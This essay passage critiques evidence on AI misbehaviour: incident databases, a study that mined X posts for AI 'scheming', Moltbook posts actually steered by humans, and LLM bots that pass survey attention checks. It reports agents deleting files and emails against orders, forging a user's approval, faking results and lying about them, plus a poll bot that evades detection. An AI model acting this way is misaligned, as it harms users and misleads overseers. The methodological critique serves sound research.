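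Trout and colleagues checked the result by recalculating it without each series in turn. Without the AI Incident Database, the 2025 ratio is 31% instead of 20%, so including the database makes the improvement look larger. They then left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply when they left out both the database and the lawsuits, which they attribute partly to gaps in the companies' figures for 2023.

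They acknowledge that their index has only three yearly values and mixes actual harm with blocked misuse and unproven legal claims. They concede that greater public interest in AI produces more reports, which can make incidents seem to rise with use. They also expect routine failures to attract less and less coverage, and suspect that this effect is much stronger.

If they are right, part of the fall in their ratio is an artefact. Incidents in the database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. For harm per dollar to have stayed the same, the chance that a harm reaches the database would have had to fall to about an eleventh of what it was in 2023. That is a large drop, and dollars are an imperfect measure of use. But leaving out one series at a time cannot show how much of the drop occurred, because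 the bias is within each series. The database added 101, 108 and 109 IDs in three successive quarters, which looks more like the result of a steady editorial workload than of a technology whose use was growing several-fold a year.

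## Screenshots on X as evidence of AI misbehaviour

An event that no journalist reports is unlikely to reach the OECD's monitor or the AI Incident Database. When a coding agent deletes a developer's files and then reports that everything is fine, the only public trace may be a screenshot the developer posts on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts on a large scale for *Scheming in the wild*. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

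The study looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. But it counted a broader category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which only has to be covert or misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an order qualifies, and so does one that hides what it has done.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

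The team searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that contained an AI term, a word suggesting deceit, disobedience or shock, and either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The last step took the posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

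| Step | What decided | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search on X | Keywords | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | A cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 posts |
| Merging duplicates | Text-matching software, then a review of the larger groups | 698 incidents |

In one incident, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote an approval message in the user's name, treated it as permission to put a website online, and then claimed the user had sent it.

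To score 5, an incident needs a transcript or screenshot that is more likely to show scheming than an ordinary fault, but the evidence can be partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility somewhat in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one, the coding agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8. None scored 9. A cut-off of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

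The team merged posts about the same incident imperfectly. It correctly counted the OpenClaw email story, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, as one incident. But it counted five posts about the coding platform Replit as five incidents, although two of them repeated earlier stories and one was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The team split them because they spanned 93 days, yet it kept together 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory, which spanned 90 days. The team describes this last review as manual, but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

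Such slips change the total very little. It matters more that at least 644 of the 698 incidents, or 92%, rest on a single post. The nine most-discussed events that the study lists account for 161 posts. The other 734 posts yielded 689 incidents, so at most 45 of those can rest on more than one post.

The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The news site Common Dreams reported the result as chatbots "increasingly going rogue", but the team had measured a rise in the number of posts that a language model classified as convincing.

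### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a post could mislead them. Somebody may have faked the transcript, the user may have given a false or exaggerated account of a real transcript, the AI system may have made an ordinary mistake that looks like scheming, or the behaviour may come from a laboratory test. They guard against all four mainly by giving instructions to the scoring model.

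To keep out fakes, the team told the model to reject promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and to consider whether the evidence was plausible. That should remove careless fakes, but anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, and the image will contain no sign of it. The study also prints the whole scoring prompt, so a forger can look up what earns a high score. People can also pose as AIs, as they did on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. In one screenshot in the study, the program that summarises Claude's reasoning for users appears to refuse to decode hidden text from Claude. The study presents this as possible evidence of one model deceiving another, and acknowledges that the team could not verify the screenshot.

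To guard against exaggeration, the team told the model to score a post below 5 if the context was unclear or the user had probably misread the situation. The model had only the post to go by, and it did not always follow its instructions. It was told to give 0 to any post without a transcript, but a case in which an agent reportedly published malicious packages on npm, a public code library, was counted as an incident based on an email exchange. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and think the emails are authentic.

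The study's rule was to treat doubtful cases as ordinary mistakes. Even so, its incidents include a case in which Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire drive after being asked to clear a cache, which the study describes as a misinterpreted instruction. According to its discussion section, limited ability may explain the most serious harms better than hidden goals do. Several other entries rely on what the AI wrote after its user confronted it. One coding agent said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Chatbots readily go along with accusations, so such a confession is weak evidence of a motive.

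The team had the model mark posts that described laboratory experiments, then excluded them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this step imperfect too, but it addresses the easiest of the four problems, because people who post research results usually label them as research.

They consider links to shared chats the most reliable evidence, arguing that users cannot doctor or fake them. The chatbot company hosts the page, so the wording is hard to forge. But a user can give a chatbot standing instructions that the shared page may not show, or request the same answer many times and share only the strangest version. A link is therefore good evidence that the model produced the words but poor evidence of why. The instructions behind the matplotlib agent became public only because its owner released them. Many coding agents run in a command line, outside the chat pages that produce these links,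 so their misbehaviour presumably reaches X mostly as screenshots.

### What a test on 52 posts can establish

Before choosing a scoring model, the team picked 52 posts, only some of which they thought showed scheming-related behaviour. Two experts scored each post, and the team compared nine language models with the experts' consensus, using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with their consensus, at 0.77. This was a fairly large test for the field. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot study with two experts and only 10 incidents.

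The higher figure does not mean that the model judges posts better than an expert. The average of two readers is steadier than either reader alone, so it is easier to agree with, and choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts slightly inflates the winner's result. A more serious limitation is that the experts and the model all scored the same screenshots. They would all give a good fake a high score, so their agreement would be excellent. The test measures whether the model scores a post as an expert would, and neither can tell from the post alone whether the event happened.

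The test is also too small to detect an error rate that would matter. The model scored 182,525 posts below 5. If it had wrongly given 5 or more to one in every thousand posts like these, about 183 of the 895 accepted posts, or a fifth, would be errors. At five in a thousand, the errors would outnumber the accepted posts, so the true rate must be lower than that. But even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, the test could not have ruled out an error rate of almost 6%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the team would need to test about 3,000 irrelevant posts without a mistake. It would be much easier to draw 100 of the 895 posts at random, contact the people who wrote them and ask for the full logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting posters for some uses of the data.

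However, a constant rate of such errors cannot explain the rise. At one in a thousand, about 31 posts in the first month and 53 in the last would be false. If each became a separate incident, subtracting them would leave 34 and 266 genuine incidents, a nearly eightfold increase. Errors could have produced the trend only if the error rate had also risen, for example because people had learned which screenshots attract attention and made more of them.

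Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend unverified reports by comparing them to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects. Nobody can verify every card, but a cluster of them can alert the regulator to a real problem. The comparison works well for finding leads but less well for tracking trends. Patients who fill in a card have no audience to impress, whereas people posting on X may. The regulator can also find out roughly how many people take a drug, but outsiders do not know how many tasks AI agents carry out.

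The journalist Bordoloi, writing for the Indian technology company Sify, objects that the study's posts come from people who chose to report odd behaviour, and he would prefer a random sample of ordinary chats. He also argues that the word "scheming" implies an intention, when an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood its instructions or lost track of the context. The study concedes much of this, although its title does not reflect these concessions.

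His own calculation is wrong, though. He divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts, gets about 0.39%, and concludes that AI systems do not scheme 99.61% of the time. The 183,420 are posts that one language model flagged as possibly relevant, so the ratio measures how strictly a second model filtered them, not how often AI systems misbehave. His proposed sample, the chats of 100 users, would probably be too small to catch behaviour this rare.

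### Why the count rose

The team's statistical tests rule out chance as an explanation of the rise from 2 incidents a day to 10, but they cannot distinguish between the other explanations. As with the incident databases, the count depends on how much AI is used, how often it misbehaves per use and how likely a case is to be recorded. If each of these had risen 1.7-fold, the count would have risen 4.9-fold.

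Use of agents had room to grow, as OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. An agent with access to a user's files and email can do things that a chatbot in a browser window cannot, so even a constant rate of misbehaviour would produce more incidents as people switched to agents. The timing fits this explanation. The count averaged only 3.6 a day in the 88 days between the first and last months, so much of the rise came in the final month.

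That month was also when the subject attracted the most attention. The matplotlib story broke in mid-February, and the 112 posts about the deleted emails appeared within 17 days, starting later in February. A developer whose agent misbehaved in March knew that other people would be interested, and may have posted a genuine screenshot that they would not have shared in October. Somebody who wanted followers knew this too, and may have posted a copycat fake. Both kinds of post would raise the count. The 1.7-fold rise in posts on the subject is a poor control for the extra attention, because those posts include jokes and general complaints from people who have never run an agent.

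The remaining possibility is that newer models are more prone to act against their users' wishes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also mention this, but say their method cannot reliably track such a change.

Existing data could separate some of these explanations. A jump in first-hand reports after a software release would suggest increased use, while a jump after a viral post would suggest increased attention. Bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, where there is much less reward for a dramatic story, would be a useful second source, as would the companies' own logs. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. This is strong evidence, independent of screenshots, that misbehaviour is real and common. But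 it does not authenticate any particular post, and it cannot confirm the trend on X because the total comes without dates or usage figures.

### The observatory's later counts

CLTR has turned the method into a permanent monitor, the Loss of Control Observatory. In its report of August 28, 2026, the observatory recorded 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The running total had reached 1,664 by August 9. The observatory averaged 11.3 recorded incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, just above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

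June's total averaged 5.3 a day, about half the March rate, and the rate then doubled again. Use of AI agents is unlikely to have halved in those three months. Developers may have fixed some of the faults, but a loss of public interest or a change in how the observatory collects posts would produce the same dip. The rate hardly grew between March and early August, so a forecast that extended the winter's fivefold rise would have been badly wrong by summer.

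The July jump also has another possible explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers that month's news that the two companies' models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Users who had read the news had a new reason to look for misbehaviour in their own agents and post what they found.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) adds that most of this year's cases came from software developers and that most caused no significant harm, although the observatory rates a growing share as more severe. In one case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia to give its user the place. The observatory considers its figures an underestimate because it relies on people reporting incidents on X. The figures probably do undercount real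 cases, but this does not show how many of the recorded cases are real.

The OECD's monitoring software then created an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), from news coverage of the July count, on the grounds that the article described several harms that had already occurred. The evidence was still a collection of posts on X, most of them probably uncorroborated. An analyst who took the OECD's entry as independent confirmation of the observatory's figures would be counting the same screenshots twice.

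## Moltbook, where people posed as AI agents

Many of the most alarming AI screenshots on X in early February 2026 came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. The developer Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28. People could read the site, but only agents were supposed to write on it. Owners told their agents, which usually ran on OpenClaw, to read a page of instructions and sign up. The agents could then post, comment and vote.

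Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, proposed a private language and published manifestos about the end of humanity. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. The site's size also impressed people. According to Brown (2026), its account on X announced 2,129 agents after 48 hours. Three days later the site claimed 1.5 million.

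### Owners, keys and confessions

Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that anyone on the internet could get into Moltbook's database. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the agents himself, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?* (Neowin puts the number at over 400,000). Without those 500,000, the average drops to about 59. The site had no limit on sign-ups, so a short program could create any number of accounts.

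The database also held the keys that agents used to log in. 404 Media reported that anyone could use it to take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. People could also decide what agents posted without exploiting this flaw. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reports that users shared screenshots in which they told their agents what to say. Nagli pointed out, in posts that NDTV summarised, that owners could also use an agent's key to post their own text with no AI involved. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem and later added a test meant to keep humans out, but neither step stops an owner from telling an agent what to post.

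Some of the most famous posts were probably staged. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, shared one that called for private spaces where humans could not watch the agents. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it. Desmarais reports in *AI or human?* that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had posed as "Agent #847,291" and posted a viral manifesto about the end of the "age of humans". His confession is itself only a post on X, and he says he did it because he thought it would be funny.

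### Telling people from agents by the clock

Confessions cover only a handful of posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how many of the agents people were steering. Li, who works at Tsinghua University, relied on the "heartbeat", a timer that wakes OpenClaw agents at set intervals, which Li took to be four hours or more. Each time, the agent looks at the site, decides whether to write something and goes back to sleep. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who demands a post right away will make them uneven.

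For each agent, Li calculated the time gaps between posts and divided the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, their typical distance from the average) by their mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, has no units, so it can be used to compare agents that post hourly with agents that post daily. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence, and left values in between undecided.

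Suppose one agent posts five times, with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, or 0.18 times the mean, so the agent counts as autonomous. A second agent has gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours, or 1.3 times the mean. Li's method would classify this agent as prompted by a person, who wrote several prompts in a row and came back the next day.

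Li released the study on February 7 and a much-changed version dated February 12.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Comments | 405,707 | 447,043 |
| Agents that wrote anything | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts an agent needed to be classified | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
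| Irregular (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The irregular share rose by half between the two versions. Li attributes the rise to the longer period and to leaving comment times out of the calculation. In the revised version, 82% of the agents had posted too rarely to classify, so the 54.8% classified as irregular were about 10% of all the agents that wrote anything.

Li first supported the timing measure with other clues. In the first version, 18.3% of the most regular agents belonged to X accounts with no followers, compared with 28.5% of the most irregular ones. The irregular agents' posts also contained more advertising and similar signs of human direction. In the revised version, neither the content nor the type of owner had a statistically significant link to the timing. Li now presents timing, content and owner type as separate aspects of human influence. But Li had originally treated their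 agreement as strong evidence that the timing measure worked, so their lack of agreement should count against it.

### The outage as a test

The main remaining evidence comes from Moltbook's outage after the security breach. The site came back on February 3, after 44 hours according to Li, though the dates in the study's methods section imply 68. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human influence returned first, and that the timing measure therefore detects human influence.

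The outage is a simpler explanation. If an agent posted exactly every four hours and the outage fell in the middle of its record, it could have nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap would be 8 hours and the standard deviation 12 hours, giving a ratio of 1.5. The agent would count as under human influence even though it posted on schedule whenever the site was running. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Without one, most agents that posted both before the outage and soon after it would be classed as irregular, regardless of who wrote their posts.

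Li's other figures fit this explanation. In two short windows after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% of active agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the whole period. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a short window leaves less time for irregularity to show, and only 9.2% counted as autonomous in the window just before the restart. The revised study also contradicts itself about who returned first. In one passage, the irregular agents do, and in another, agents on timers resume before the human operators. Either way, a quick return shows mainly that an owner was paying attention, since every owner had to log in again.

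The timer may not produce even gaps between posts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a default heartbeat of 30 minutes and instructions for agents to post when they have something to share. If an agent has a one-in-eight chance of posting each time it wakes, it posts every four hours on average, but the gaps vary widely. The ratio for such an agent is the square root of 1 − 1/8, or 0.94, and it would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three in four wakings. Dictated posts can also look autonomous, because an owner can schedule them at regular intervals. Li acknowledges this, and that nobody has a set of posts of known origin on which to test the method.

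The study's best-known result is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. For each theme, Li found the first post containing certain keywords and checked how regularly the agent behind it posted. The first agents to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency were irregular, the first to post anti-human content fell between irregular and regular, and the other two had posted too rarely to classify. But only 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847 to the fourth power is 0.51). The keywords are also broad, including "existence" and "awareness", and the post that supposedly started the consciousness theme was about error correction.

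The revised version adds that anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, which Li reads as a sign that it depended on people. But talk of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes that theme to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested it to agents, so a drop after the restart can't show who wrote the earlier posts.

Li wrote the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis and warns that errors may remain. Its most solid finding, about a different kind of fake activity, is that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on February 5. These made up 32% of the comments in the first version. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median delay between them was 12 seconds. This strongly suggests a script, but one person or several could have run it.

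### A mixture that nobody has separated

The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and called the question of who wrote them "fundamentally ambiguous". Li quotes this as a challenge to overcome. After the revisions, the institute looks closer to being right, at least about what share of posts across the whole site humans wrote.

Text detectors offer a partial answer. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* found that language models had written most of its sample, and that the few human-written posts drew a disproportionate share of the conversation. The sample is small and GPTZero sells the detector, but the result agrees with the confessions. However, a detector can't show whose idea a post was. If an owner asks an agent for a manifesto against humanity, the text is machine-written even though the idea is the owner's.

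*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that even an agent nobody prompts follows files in which its owner set its personality, beliefs and posting rules. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Schlicht has replied that people can influence the agents but that the agents also make their own decisions. A single post can reflect both human influence and an agent's decisions, so probably no method could sort every post as one or the other.

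Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests the more practical test of checking whether a post corresponds to something that happened. If an agent complains about the cryptocurrency site its owner makes it work on, a reader can check whether the site exists. The same blog's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent's story that matched something its owner had posted on Reddit months earlier. The test would also help with the incidents that researchers gather from X, but not with a manifesto, which doesn't report anything a reader could check.

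In research on how AI agents behave, the false records are the posts written by people, whereas in polls and reviews they are the AI-generated ones. Even a small number of false records can decide the result. Anti-human content made up only 0.43% of posts before the outage, so people could have staged all of it by writing fewer than one post in 200. A detector that correctly labelled 99% of posts couldn't rule that out, because its errors would outnumber the anti-human posts.

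### Counting agents

The fake population also misled people trying to measure how widely AI agents were used. By February 12, Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents. Li's data, which run to February 10, contain 55,932 agents that had posted or commented, about 2% of that number. Li collected all the posts but only about a ninth of the comments, so some agents that only commented are missing. The first version of Li's paper, which tried to cover every comment, found 22,020 active agents by February 5, when the site had claimed 1.5 million. If those 22,020 are the real population, the contamination share of the registration count is 98.5%, and the count is about 68 times too high.

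Li identified 18,651 owner accounts in the first version's data, or little more than one active agent per owner. The average of 88 agents per owner therefore seems to consist mainly of registrations that never led to a post. Some people may have controlled several owner accounts, since 31% of these had no followers and were easy to create.

Comment counts were no more reliable. Zenity Labs found posts with 43,000 to 113,000 comments, and some of these posts had stayed at the top of the site for more than 17 days. Each time the timer woke an agent, it could find the same posts and comment again. An agent that did so every half hour for 17 days would leave 816 comments on one post, so about 140 such agents could produce 113,000. Votes did not accumulate this way because an agent's second vote cancelled its first.

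Zenity Labs also put links in its own posts and logged the internet addresses of the agents that opened them. It counted just over 1,000 addresses in under a week and concluded that it had seen hundreds of active agents, not the tens of thousands that the site's figures suggested. The team calls this a lower bound because new posts disappeared from view within minutes. Zenity's and Li's data together leave a wide range for the number of active agents, but even the highest estimate is far below the registered total.

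Researchers still repeated the site's claims. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) cites over two million registered agents and states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage total of more than 2.8 million agents and treats their posts as voluntary social activity, like developers helping one another on Stack Overflow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) more cautiously asks whether the posting is social or an "as-if performance". Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

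## Opinion polls and the program that can answer them

Pollsters worry about programs that pose as people, the reverse of what happened on Moltbook. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built such a program and tested it for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, November 2025). This is the study that the OECD's monitor filed as an incident, although Westwood had not interfered with any poll.

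### A respondent with a persona and a memory

The program has two parts. One reads each page of a survey, including pictures and videos, and enters the answers. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which decides what to answer. Before each survey, the model receives a persona whose age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state are drawn at random, with odds based on census figures. It also keeps a record of its earlier answers and has to stay consistent with them. Answering as an 88-year-old, the model reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, because its persona's children had grown up. The average rent it reported rose from $591 a month for the poorest personas to $2,154 for the richest.

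Westwood repeated each main experiment with 300 personas and evaluated 43,800 answers to 139 questions. In his best-known result, the program passed 99.8% of attention checks, making 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials. Pollsters use these checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch people who aren't reading. No persona claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so pollsters probably couldn't catch the program with trap questions like the one about the space station in Mercer's survey either.

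The program did leave some traces. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, more than most people could. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for a person, such as reciting part of the Constitution. Real respondents would presumably decline less consistently.

The 99.8% pass rate measures only the quality of the answers, because Westwood saved time by taking them directly from the language model, without passing them through survey pages. He separately showed the whole program filling in a survey on Qualtrics, a commercial survey site, but a site that monitors how respondents move and type might still have recognised a machine. He acknowledges that he did not compare the answers with those of real people. A literature review by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys*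 (2026), nevertheless calls the model's answers "indistinguishable from human responses".

A short added instruction could shift the program's answers heavily toward either party. Without one, 38% of personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. An instruction to favour the Republicans raised this to 97%, and one to favour the Democrats cut it to 1%. The personas' stated party affiliation hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the balance of parties in the sample would have missed the manipulation.

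The program can also distort research without any such instruction. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy than another kind of state. The gap in support was 34 points among the synthetic respondents and 9 points among people in an earlier replication. In most trials, the model's output correctly identified the researchers' hypothesis. An experiment on whether a frightening news story makes people more worried about AI could have the same problem, because its purpose is just as easy to guess.

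### How few answers reverse a poll

Westwood collected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have changed which candidate led. For example, a 2-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people amounts to 30 people, so adding 31 false respondents who all choose the trailing candidate would put that candidate ahead by one. The false respondents would make up only 2% of the enlarged sample.

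The number of false answers needed to reverse a poll's result is roughly the lead multiplied by the number of real answers, so the low figures for the election mainly reflect how close it was. If a question divides the public 60 to 40, an attacker needs to add about 300 false answers to 1,500 real ones, which makes them a sixth of the final sample. If 51% of the same 1,500 people favoured a proposed AI law and 49% opposed it, 31 false answers could reverse the result.

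A 2-point lead is also well within the margin of error. In an even race with 1,500 respondents, the margin on the lead is about 5 points either way, so a careful pollster would call the result a tie both before and after the attack. Westwood calculates that it would have taken 55 to 97 false respondents to move the new result outside the margin of error.

Planted answers are more dangerous when analysts average many polls, because averaging reduces chance errors but not planted ones. Westwood simulated ten polls in which an attacker added fewer than 30 answers to each of five samples of 1,500. Thirty answers would move each of those five polls by about 2 points and the ten-poll average by about 1, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

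Westwood estimates that a completed survey costs the operator about five cents and typically pays $1.50. But the operator also needs an account that a survey company accepts and then invites to surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he showed only that a program can finish a survey when given the link. They say that to threaten polls, the program would have to belong to a panel, have a credible history and show no sign of coordinating with its copies. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, compares the difference to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. Westwood himself says that an attacker's accounts would have to be selected for the survey, and that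 samples drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune.

### Looking for programs on real platforms

The largest search for such programs so far is by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents through 13 routes on 10 platforms and ran a detection tool made by Prolific, the company that runs the panel of the same name. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the routes. It flagged about 16% of the 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

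The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed little comprehension. When the team gave three chatbots the same survey, the chatbots outscored people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the flagged responses came mostly from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. That inference is reasonable for the responses the tool caught, but it doesn't cover any capable programs the tool missed.

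Prolific paid for the study, and its business depends on researchers trusting its respondents. Two authors work for the company and a third used to advise it, while the academics on the team told Retraction Watch that they received no payment. Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He points to Prolific's financial stake and notes that outsiders cannot verify the result because they cannot examine the tool.

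Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the audit, make a similar complaint about Westwood. He published the code for his analysis but, to prevent misuse, withheld the scripts that enter answers on a survey site. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific invited him to run his program against the company's checks. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test.

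Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes how the company tested the tool. Five AI agents each completed a survey 25 times, as did 125 members of Prolific's panel with the highest approval ratings. The tool classified every agent and every person correctly. (Retraction Watch gives the number of people as 124.)

The tool made no mistakes on the 124 people in the test, but its false-positive rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly flagged a share *f* of people, the chance of no mistakes among 124 people would be (1 − *f*) to the power of 124. At *f* = 2.4% this is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the test cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, 4,800 human respondents would set off about 115 false alarms, more than twice the total number of alarms the tool raised on the 12 routes. The real rate must therefore have been lower,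 but every alarm on those routes could still have been false. Any false alarms would mean there were even fewer agents, which supports the conclusion that agents are rare.

The more serious possibility is that the tool misses some agents. The 125 successful detections came from only five agents, four of them commercial products and one built by Prolific's own engineers, and 25 runs of one agent probably look much alike. If the five had been a random sample of all agents in use, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing up to 45% of the other kinds, but Prolific chose agents it knew about. If the tool caught only 55% of agents and flagged 1% of responses, the true share would be just under 2%. For the true share to be 10%, the tool would have to miss nine in ten.

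An academic audit found higher figures. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person to measure how often humans fail. Too many people failed several of the tests, so the team kept the five that worked best and counted anyone who failed at least one of them.

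| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The 6% failure rate on Prolific does not differ significantly from the 2.4% among people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent, the estimated share of agents after correcting for false alarms would be about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. The figures probably overstate the number of agents, because people who look up answers or paste text can also fail the tests. That may be why Zhang and colleagues report much higher figures than the Prolific audit. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 people per platform.

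Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could take the survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the questions. Agents working alone with a strengthened version of Westwood's instructions also failed. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 minutes for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment.

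At that price, nobody would use it to earn survey fees, but somebody who wants to change a poll's result does not need to make a profit. Reversing the 2-point lead above with 31 such answers would cost less than $200, plus whatever it takes to obtain 31 accounts and get them invited. Financial fraud and political manipulation therefore need separate estimates. The audits provide a good deal of evidence about fraud, but a small, well-prepared attack on a single poll would barely affect their results.

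Earlier reports of agents in real samples have not always held up. One Dutch team suggested that unusual response times in data it had collected through Prolific were a sign of bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team concedes that another researcher convincingly showed this evidence to be insufficient, but it still considers such studies vulnerable.

### The older problem of human fraud

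People cheated on surveys long before language models existed. The review by NORC gives an estimated fraud rate of 15 to 30% across the market research industry and lists far worse cases. One research project received 981 responses within four hours, of which three were authentic. The organisers of an American beekeeping survey accepted 4% of 2,622 responses. These extreme cases are weak evidence about established panels, which at least keep some record of their members. NORC also sells access to a randomly recruited panel, so it has a commercial interest in how such panels compare with other sources of respondents.

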